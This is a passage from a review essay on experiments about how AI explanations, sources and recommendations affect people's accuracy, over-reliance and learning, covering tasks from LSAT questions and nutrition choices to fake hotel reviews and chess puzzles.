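In a second study, 100 students solved ten matrices with an AI that was right on six. Seeing the AI's answer made them considerably more accurate than working alone. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities for each option did not significantly improve accuracy further. Students with written explanations recovered least often from the AI's errors, and students with probabilities recovered most often. This looks like persuasion, but the differences in recovery were not significant (p = .055). A p-value this close to the conventional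 threshold is weak evidence of a difference and doesn't show that there is none, especially as the researchers had not calculated in advance how many participants they would need.

The results for LSAT questions were the opposite. 80 students again worked with an AI that was right six times in ten. Those who read its written explanations were the most accurate and the best at recovering from its errors, ahead of both students who saw probabilities and students who read explanations by human experts. This is surprising because in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of question, adding explanations written by a researcher to a confidence score gave no further benefit.

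Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format of an explanation has to suit the task. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a written explanation can lay out its structure, and readers may notice a bad step. People must translate a written explanation of a matrix back into shapes before they can use it. Written directions were useless in the mazes for a similar reason, because checking them took too much work.

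Part of the written explanations' lead over probabilities may also come from the probabilities being bad, a possibility the paper mentions. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the matrices, its probabilities were often spread over several options, so people could see that its answer was uncertain. The two studies used different models as well as different tasks, so no single cause can be isolated.

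In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found that participants got 36.0% of LSAT questions right alone, where guessing would give 20%, and 46.1% with advice from a language model. Participants could have reached 62.1% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, point out that the 46.1% was also four points below the model's own score, which Bo and colleagues had set at 50%.

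### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud sessions with a preregistered experiment on 308 people, enough to separate the effects of several features of a language model's response. Participants answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. Half the answers were wrong, and each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

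| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts out negative because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

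Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about nine points and of wrong answers by about seven, averaged over questions with and without sources. This is better evidence of persuasion than Palod and colleagues' experiment, because more than twice as many people took part and each saw every kind of response. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without sources, 65.3% of participants would have asked one after an unexplained wrong answer, compared with 27.6% after an explained wrong answer. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the error.

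Sources had a more useful effect, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones (p = .002 for the difference between the two effects when there was no explanation). They let people verify an answer, which an explanation from the same model does not. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question, and when Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open them. Even people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. They may also have been more careful to begin with.

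Kim and colleagues took the sources from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links would presumably help much less, and could do harm by making an answer look researched.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions.

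People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, and about 70% when the explanation contradicted the answer, so the contradictions helped people reject wrong answers only slightly more often than no explanation did. The contradictions also occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Stronger and weaker wording

If explanations work by persuasion, people should accept predictions more often when the explanations are worded more persuasively. Marusich and colleagues tested this on 320 people. Participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, and GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive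 style. The explanations were similar in length, and participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

Accuracy didn't change detectably as the wording grew more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had expected it to fall. Explanations did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03), but the neutral version had the clearest effect and the extremely persuasive version a weaker one. People may have noticed the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme texts. A plain paragraph of reasons seems to be enough to make people more likely to follow a prediction, and persuasive language seems to add nothing.

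An exploratory analysis suggests why the extra compliance didn't improve accuracy, even though GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. With the prediction alone, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. In Palod and colleagues' averages, by contrast, most explanations raised acceptance of right answers far more than of wrong ones. The tasks may account for the difference, because a calculus derivation can contain a visible mistake, while a paragraph about a student's absences and study hours can sound equally reasonable whether the student passes or fails.

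People also took longer to decide when they saw the extremely persuasive explanations, even without counting the time they spent reading while the text was still appearing. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of people who saw one of the two persuasive versions, but that difference could be due to chance.

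Explanations may also distort people's confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Marusich and colleagues found no sign that their explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but their participants could adjust their confidence using feedback after every case, which chatbot users rarely get.

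Breaking the reasons into smaller pieces doesn't seem to help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which a language model analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to the AI's recommendation. People's decisions did not improve significantly, whether they saw these analyses one at a time or all together.

### Screening proposals and pricing cars

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, and participants had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas with a social purpose, used real submissions. A team led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School had 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluate 48 proposals for a 2024 challenge on health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to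 pass or fail a proposal, and some also saw its reasons. The experiment produced 3,002 evaluations, each of one proposal by one screener, according to UMass.

The title of an early version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), favoured the explained recommendations, but the researchers later concluded something close to the opposite. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes them as finding that unexplained recommendations improved decision quality and explained ones did not, although people complied with the explained ones more. Evaluators who read the reasons were also less likely to challenge a wrong recommendation. This would be the section's strongest evidence that written reasons can cancel the benefit of good advice, because people were doing a real task, but the press report gives no effect sizes. The right decision about a health proposal is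 also partly a matter of judgement, so the result depends more than usual on how the researchers defined quality.

In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations written by GPT-5.1 improved decisions by two to four points. This result is compatible with the previous finding, although it seems to contradict it. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). Because the model was usually right, this improved the average decision even though people became no better at catching its errors.

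The paper suggests that the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car. Buyers learned, for example, that the AI had rated the mileage as high for the price, but they could already see both. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so rejecting the AI's verdict was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Even the group given the most information made the right decision on only 66.9% of the cars, eight percentage points below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

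## Nutrition choices and whether people learn from explained advice

An explanation that does little for the current decision might still be worth showing if it helps people decide better later without it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured both effects in the same people. A recommendation with an explanation improved people's choices but produced no detectable learning, whereas an explanation without a recommendation improved their choices and helped them learn.

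### Three questions about each fact

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The quiz had three questions on each of eight facts, in mixed order. People answered the first question about each fact on their own, which showed what they already knew. They answered the second under one of three conditions and the third on their own again, which showed what they had learned.

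- With minimal feedback, people had no help and then learned only whether they were right.
- With explanation feedback, people had no help and then learned whether they were right and read the relevant fact.
- With AI help, people got assistance from a simulated "Meal Assistant" and no feedback on their answer.

Each participant went through all three conditions, with different facts in each. In earlier research, people learned no more from minimal feedback than from no feedback, but they learned a good deal from explanation feedback. These two conditions therefore give rough lower and upper bounds on how much learning to expect.

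Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement with a measure called normalized change. For gains, it is the share of the possible improvement that a person made:

normalized change = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

For losses, it is the share of the first score that the person lost:

normalized change = (later score − first score) / first score

If the score stays the same, normalized change is zero. Suppose someone gets 50% right before the help, 70% with it and 60% afterwards. The immediate benefit is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and learning is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If they had dropped to 40% afterwards, learning would have been −0.1/0.5 = −0.2.

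The measure adjusts for people with high starting scores having less room to improve, but it weights gains and losses unequally. Rising from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, while falling from 80% to 60% scores only −0.25. This imbalance matters because eight facts divided among three conditions leave fewer than three per condition on average, so scores vary a lot by chance. With two questions at each stage, someone who learns nothing and always has a 70% chance of being right would average about 0.08. A score above zero is therefore evidence of learning only if it also exceeds the score for minimal feedback.

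### Three kinds of help

In Experiment 1, people saw the Meal Assistant's recommendation and the relevant fact before they chose. In Experiment 2, they chose first, then saw both and could change their answer. This two-step workflow had reduced over-reliance in earlier work from the same group. In Experiment 3, people saw only the fact and had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured.

| Experiment | Immediate benefit, AI help | Immediate benefit, minimal feedback | Learning, AI help | Learning, minimal feedback | Learning, explanation feedback |
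|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2: own answer first, then both (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| 3: explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved the decision at hand compared with minimal feedback (p = 0.0004 in Experiment 1 and p < 0.0001 in the others). In Experiment 1, however, people did not learn significantly more from the recommendation and explanation than from minimal feedback (Z = 0.68). They did learn significantly more when they read the same explanation as feedback after answering (p = 0.018), so they could learn from the explanation itself.

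Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn in Experiment 2 because answering first should make them think. But participants did not learn significantly more than with minimal feedback (Z = 0.71), and they learned much less than with explanation feedback (p < 0.0001).

In Experiment 3, people who saw only the explanation learned significantly more than people who got minimal feedback (p = 0.0007) and about as much as people who got explanation feedback. The effect size was r = 0.23, between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.1) and a medium one (0.3). The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants (270 according to the results, 300 according to the introduction), and every significant difference replicated.

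People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who enjoy it less. Gajos and Mamykina combined the original experiment with the replication and divided participants by their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy such thinking. With the explanation alone, learning averaged 0.388 in the high group and 0.255 in the low group (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly under either kind of feedback.

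### Why leaving out the recommendation might help

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learn from an explanation when they have to use it to reach the answer. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat must find the avocado in one of the meals and connect it to the question, but can skip that step if also shown which meal to choose. The idea came partly from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows showing where to turn, and learned more about their surroundings.

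The results fit this account but don't prove it. The researchers did not measure how hard people thought, and they never compared explanations with and without a recommendation in the same experiment. Also, most people in Experiment 1 were unpaid volunteers, while most in Experiment 3 were paid crowd workers. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, since everyone in the replication was a volunteer and people learned similar amounts from the two kinds of feedback in all three experiments.

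A more worrying difference is that green arrows pointed to the explanation in Experiment 3 but to the recommended meal in the other two experiments. People may have learned more in Experiment 3 only because the arrows made them read the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina consider this a minor influence, because people learned from explanation feedback without any arrows. But that feedback appeared after people had answered, when no recommendation competed for their attention, so the arrows could still have mattered.

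The researchers also consider two possible reasons why explanation feedback taught people more than the two-step workflow did. People may pay more attention to information from human experts than from an AI, or to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice. Neither explains Experiment 3, where people learned from an explanation that also came from the AI.

The task was unusually well suited to explanations without recommendations because there were only two meals and the explanation was a single fact that nearly revealed the answer. A doctor choosing among several drugs might read that one feature of the case matters and still not know which drug it favours. The experiments also had no advice-only condition, so they can't show whether the explanation added to the recommendation's immediate benefit.

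The Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions warned that it sometimes made mistakes. This strengthens the negative results, because people failed to learn even from perfect advice, but it makes the positive result less certain. If an explanation is wrong, people who have to reason from it might reach a wrong answer and remember it. The test also came almost immediately, since the median participant finished the whole study in six minutes.

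### Right advice with wrong reasons

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from wrong explanations. The researchers asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone judged six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice, which was always right, but in one group its explanations justified the right label with features of a different style.

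| Support (40 people each) | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change since first test | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

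The test results do not establish the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations damaged people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The reported changes also imply that they had started about seven points behind. They improved by only 2.5 points less than the other group, and they still did better on the last test than on the first.

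Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell sharply when people stopped receiving incorrect explanations. However, it fell by about 23 points both for this group and for people who had seen advice without explanations. Anyone who loses access to an AI that is always right will probably make more mistakes, even if they have learned something from it.

There is better evidence that incorrect explanations affected people's understanding of the styles. After the last test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored lower than people who had seen advice alone (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly lower than people who had received no support. People were also less accurate while viewing incorrect explanations than while viewing correct ones (p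 = 0.021), although the advice was right in both cases.

People seem to have learned mostly from the advice itself, since those who saw advice alone improved as much as those who also saw correct explanations. In the nutrition experiments, people did not learn from a recommendation even when it came with an explanation. The difference may be that they had help with each nutrition fact only once, while here they saw four correctly labelled buildings in each style. People can learn to recognise a style from enough examples without being able to describe it. The correct labels may also have limited the harm from the wrong explanations. A real AI that gave wrong explanations of a style would probably mislabel some buildings too.

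### Explaining a likely mistake

Explanations can also be made more instructive without leaving out the recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and compared it with a choice that people were likely to make instead. A contrastive explanation of this kind gives the reasons for choosing one option rather than the other.

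Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that she could do it indoors with a group.

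To produce these comparisons, the researchers built two scoring models. One learned from an exercise scientist's choices how much weight to give intensity, goals and preferences. The other learned from crowd workers' choices and predicted the exercise that an untrained person would pick. For each feature, the system then calculated

advantage = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

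A positive advantage favoured the AI's choice, and a negative one favoured the alternative. Features with an advantage of zero were left out because they could not explain why one exercise was better than the other. GPT-4 turned the remaining features into sentences.

The analysis covered 628 people. They made five choices alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14 cases (71.4%). The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

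| Support | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely human choice | 47% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own earlier answer | 43% |

People learned more from the comparison with a likely human choice than from the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). The difference was eight percentage points, or 0.4 more right answers out of five. People who saw one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than people without AI.

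This result complicates Gajos and Mamykina's account, because people learned even though the recommendation was on the screen. Comparing the options can't fully explain why they learned, since the nutrition explanations also focused on the fact that separated the two meals. Repetition may again have helped, because intensity, goals and preferences mattered in case after case. People may still need to engage with an explanation to learn from it, as the account holds, but there seems to be more than one way to get them to do so.

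It is also unclear how much the benefit depends on predicting the person's mistake. People learned somewhat less when the AI's choice was compared with a random exercise than with their predicted choice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Comparing the AI's choice with the person's actual answer worked no better than using the predicted choice, and not significantly better than a one-sided explanation, even though it should have been ideal for correcting a misconception. People who had to answer first also felt less competent and less free to make their own choice than people who saw the predicted comparison from the start.

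Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% during the main task, but only from the groups with AI. This may have made AI help look more instructive than it was, so the comparison with the no-AI group needs some caution. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations is more reliable because the same rule applied to both.

Contrastive explanations did not make people better at handling wrong advice. People accepted 58% of wrong recommendations whether they saw a one-sided explanation or the predicted comparison, and their overall accuracy with help was similar (58% and 56%). When the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was wrong too, so comparing the two would not reveal the right answer. An explanation can therefore teach people more without helping them make better decisions while they are using it.

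How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and people who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (r = −0.09). Need for cognition made no significant difference, unlike in the nutrition experiments. People who were more willing to consider other views benefited more from the predicted comparison, scoring 52% afterwards compared with 42% for less willing people (p = 0.01).

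An earlier attempt to tailor help to each person had less success with learning. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained systems on records of past decisions to pick the most useful of four kinds of help for each case, including an explanation alone. Systems trained to improve immediate accuracy improved it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. A system trained to improve learning taught people more than the accuracy system only in the first experiment, and only those low in need for cognition.

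### Days and weeks later

Gajos and Mamykina, Spitzer and colleagues, and Buçinca and colleagues all tested people within minutes, but results don't always change after a short delay. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had programmed without AI scored 53% on a quiz about their work, compared with 41% for students who had used ChatGPT (p = 0.010), and the gap was the same 48 hours later. But the students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, and the study tested AI help in general rather than explained advice.

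A longer study of explained advice found no lasting benefit. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 points. When people judged the new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001).

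Rani and colleagues warn that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation over time, but their study had no comparison group that practised without AI. Over the four weeks, people's accuracy at the start of sessions, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127). Accuracy at the end of sessions fell more, but this may partly reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of waiting for the chatbot. The study gives no sign that people learned to spot fake news, but it is weak evidence that their ability to do so declined.

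*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group and retested people after about ten days. The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to three groups. One group saw an AI's verdict on each news claim, with supporting evidence and sources. Another used the AI to explore different kinds of evidence and update their own judgement. The third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who checked claims themselves using any websites or tools they liked.

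| Group | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Both kinds of AI help made a large difference at first, but ten days later neither group judged new claims better than people who had only read unrelated news. The margin of error, based on the reported statistics, is about eight points, so a modest benefit is possible. On claims they had seen before, people who had used the AI still scored eight or nine points higher than the news group. They seem to have remembered some answers without learning how to check new claims.

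Like the nutrition explanations given without a recommendation, guided exploration left more of the work to the user than a ready-made verdict did, but it did not teach people to judge new claims. Apart from the delay, the tests also differed in what they required. People could reuse the fact they had just read in the nutrition quiz, whereas judging a new claim requires a general method.

A mathematics trial suggests that withholding answers can still help students after practice ends. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, though that is a weaker result than teaching students more than they would have learned alone.

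People who searched for themselves did best in Churina and colleagues' delayed test, but they were not part of the original random assignment, and only 45.8% returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who returned may have been more capable or more motivated. The group was also slightly more accurate after ten days without any tools than it had been with the whole web available, which would be surprising if practice were the only cause. Churina and colleagues report that the group stays ahead even after they adjust cautiously for dropout. Even if searching does build a lasting skill, people who searched for themselves were about 11 points less accurate during practice than people who used the AI.

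## Fake hotel reviews and explanations used for training

In the nutrition and exercise experiments, any learning happened while an AI was helping people decide. Explanations can also go into a tutorial that people finish before they start the task. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, built such tutorials from a model that detects fake hotel reviews. The tutorials made people slightly better at the task when working alone, and seem to have helped more when the model's highlights stayed on the screen.

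### What the model had to teach

The researchers used 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. Half were real reviews from TripAdvisor, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made up the other half by imagining a stay. People can hardly tell the two apart, but a simple model correctly classified 86.3% of reviews it had not seen. One of its clues was the word "Chicago", which is more common in the fakes because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than particular places in it.

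Lai and colleagues argue that people can learn more from explanations in tasks like detecting fake reviews than in recognising objects in photographs. People label the photographs, and the model learns to imitate their judgements. The label on a hotel review depends on whether the author really stayed there, so a model can find patterns that people don't know about.

The researchers used five tutorials. One was a list of guidelines from scientific papers, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and that real ones include more about the room and its location. Three others each used a set of ten example reviews. People judged each review, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction, and the ten words that mattered most to the model, in red if they suggested a fake and green if they suggested a real review. The researchers picked one set at random, one to cover as many important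 words as possible, and one so that important words came up again after a gap (spaced repetition). The fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the spaced-repetition examples.

In Experiment 1, 480 people judged 20 new reviews each without any help.

| Tutorial (80 people each) | Accuracy alone afterwards | Found the tutorial useful | Length of whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 10.0 min |
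| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 min |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 min |
| Examples chosen for coverage | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 min |
| Spaced examples | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 min |
| Guidelines and spaced examples | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 min |

Only the guidelines (p = 0.02) and the random examples (p = 0.007) improved accuracy significantly compared with no tutorial, and the tutorials didn't differ significantly from one another. Carefully chosen examples had no visible advantage over random ones. However, spaced repetition mainly helps people remember things for longer, so a test a few minutes later may have missed its benefit. People's opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy, since the random examples had the highest accuracy but the lowest ratings.

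The experiment doesn't show that people learned from the explanations. The group without a tutorial had no practice, while people who studied examples also saw ten reviews with the right answers. A fairer comparison group would have practised on the same reviews without the highlights.

Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students suggest one reason the gains were small. Seven of the 12 who studied examples memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why a word suggested that a review was genuine or fake. The highlights marked "Chicago" as suspicious but didn't explain why, and knowing the reason would have helped the students recognise other signs of an imagined stay.

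### Live highlights after a tutorial

In Experiment 2, another 480 people all took the combined tutorial, and the researchers varied what they saw during the test. People with no help scored 60.4%. Highlighting the important words in a single colour did not help (57.8%), but red and green highlights raised accuracy to 70.7% (p < 0.001). Adding the model's verdict gave 72.3%, which was not a significant improvement.

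The colours alone may have revealed the model's verdict, because a reader can see whether a review is mostly red or mostly green. No group saw the verdict without highlights, so much of the ten-point gain could have come from the verdict rather than the reasons for it.

Experiment 3 compared highlights from different models, again with 480 people. The simple model was linear, like the apartment model, and gave every word a fixed weight. The other was BERT, a deep language model that processes each word in context. The researchers explained BERT's predictions with LIME and with BERT's own attention values, which measure how much weight it gives each word but not which prediction the word supports. Everyone saw highlights during the test, and half also took a tutorial of spaced examples with the same kind of highlights.

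| Highlights | Model's own accuracy | People without a tutorial | People with a tutorial | Gain from the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 86.3% | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 points |
| BERT, through LIME | 90.9% | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 points |
| BERT, attention | 90.9% | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 points |

People learned more from the linear model than from BERT, even though the linear model was less accurate. One likely reason is that "Chicago" counts towards a fake by the same amount in every review in the linear model, so what people learn from one example holds for the next. BERT can treat the same word differently from sentence to sentence. Lai and colleagues also point to earlier work in which the linear model's important words came from a narrower set, which gives learners more chances to see each one.

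The linear model's highlights are also exact because they come directly from its weights, while LIME only approximates what BERT does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that this kind of difference can affect learning. People practised predicting an AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness, with feedback after each of 20 attempts. When the explanations were fully correct, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh attempt. When they were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, average accuracy was never reliably above chance.

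Even so, Experiment 3 is better evidence about on-screen highlights than about teaching. The linear model's highlights were already about five points better than LIME's among people who had no tutorial. The two gains from training differ by only three points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 80. Nobody took a BERT tutorial and then worked without highlights, which would have directly tested what the tutorial taught.

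### Separating practice from use

A study can separately measure the value of explanations in training and their value during use by independently varying whether people see them during practice and whether they see them during the test. This takes four groups, all given the same cases and recommendations. Weeks later, everyone takes another test on new cases without the tool.

| Illustration: accuracy in the first test | No explanations in the test | Explanations in the test |
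|---|---|---|
| No explanations in practice | 60% | 66% |
| Explanations in practice | 68% | 69% |

Here, practice with explanations adds 8 points for people who then work without them and 3 points for people who still have them. Showing explanations on the screen adds 6 points for untrained people but only 1 point for trained people, who already know most of what the explanations contain. Results from untrained people alone would therefore suggest keeping the explanations on the screen. Comparing only untrained people without explanations to trained people with them would show a gain of 9 points, but not that practice alone could provide 8 of them.

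For trained people, the extra percentage point may not be worth the time. If reading an explanation takes 10 seconds, reading 100 of them takes almost 17 minutes. Those 100 explanations help untrained people get six more cases right, but trained people only one more. One more correct case could justify the time in cancer diagnosis, but it wouldn't in content moderation.

The delayed test measures how much of the 8-point difference lasts. The clearest comparison is between the two groups that had no explanations in the first test, because the other two saw more of them.

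Lai and colleagues report their results for the linear model's highlights and the spaced examples in the same table, although they did not run all four groups in one experiment.

| Hotel reviews | No highlights in the test | Highlights in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 54.6% | 64.1% |
| Tutorial | 57.9% | 72.8% |

The pattern is the opposite of the one in the illustration. The tutorial added about 3 points for people working alone and 9 for people with highlights, and the highlights added more for trained people (15 points) than for untrained people (10). Perhaps the tutorial mainly taught people how to read the highlights. However, the top and bottom rows each combine two experiments, and the pattern almost disappears with the combined tutorial, which added about 5 points without highlights and 7 with them.

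Training may also have saved time. When shown the linear model's highlights, trained people took 6.1 minutes to judge 20 reviews, and untrained people took 9.7. The tutorial seems to have taken about six minutes, judging by the average session lengths, so trained people would make up that time after roughly 35 reviews if the difference in speed lasted. It might not last, because untrained people were still getting used to the task during the test.

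### What can go wrong in a training study

People get better at most tasks with practice, so the group that practises without explanations has to do the same cases and get the same feedback. Training time also matters, and accuracy figures alone don't show it. In Experiment 1, the guidelines and the random examples produced the same gain in accuracy, but the guidelines took four or five minutes and the examples about eight, so the guidelines were the better choice for training people quickly.

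A study also has to assign how people practise rather than let them choose. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have lost practice by asking, or asked because they found the puzzles hard. The first solo round helps separate these explanations, but random assignment would be more convincing.

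Delayed tests also lose participants, as in Churina and colleagues' study of news claims. If tedious explanations drove away everyone but the keen learners, the explanation group would score better even if it had learned nothing extra. Researchers can compare the initial scores of people who returned and people who didn't, but this won't reveal differences in motivation. Paying people well to return probably works better than any statistical adjustment.

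Finally, the test cases must be new. In the same study, AI help had a lasting benefit only on claims people had already seen. Even new cases can be too similar to the old ones. Lai and colleagues tested people on reviews they hadn't seen, but these were also about Chicago hotels, and the same kind of writer produced the fakes. They acknowledge that "Chicago" could mean something different in a review of a New York hotel. Language models now write fake reviews too, and people do no better than chance at spotting fake product reviews written by these models, so the old clues may not help much.

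The practice task can also let people avoid learning. *Verification Learning Theory* points out that someone who trusts an AI can complete an ordinary judgement task by copying its verdict without reading the evidence. It proposes practice questions that people can answer only by doing the relevant check, even when the AI's verdict is right. For example, a trainee might have to pick out the detail that breaks a rule instead of just accepting or rejecting a claim.

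*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) offers some indirect support for this idea. It analyzed conversations between people and an AI in two game-based problem-solving studies, with 139 and 111 participants. People later did better on their own if the AI had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next move. These are only correlations, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to get the next move.

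### Teaching chess grandmasters

Most people are bad at spotting fake reviews, so they had plenty of room to learn from a model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters, who were already among the best players in the world. They presented the grandmasters with ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

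The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity behind its plans. They kept the patterns that contained something missing from human games and could be taught to another AI through examples, then found chess positions that illustrated each one. In one position, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good square, but AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then retreats it to that square.

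Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles alone. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas, again alone. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
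| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

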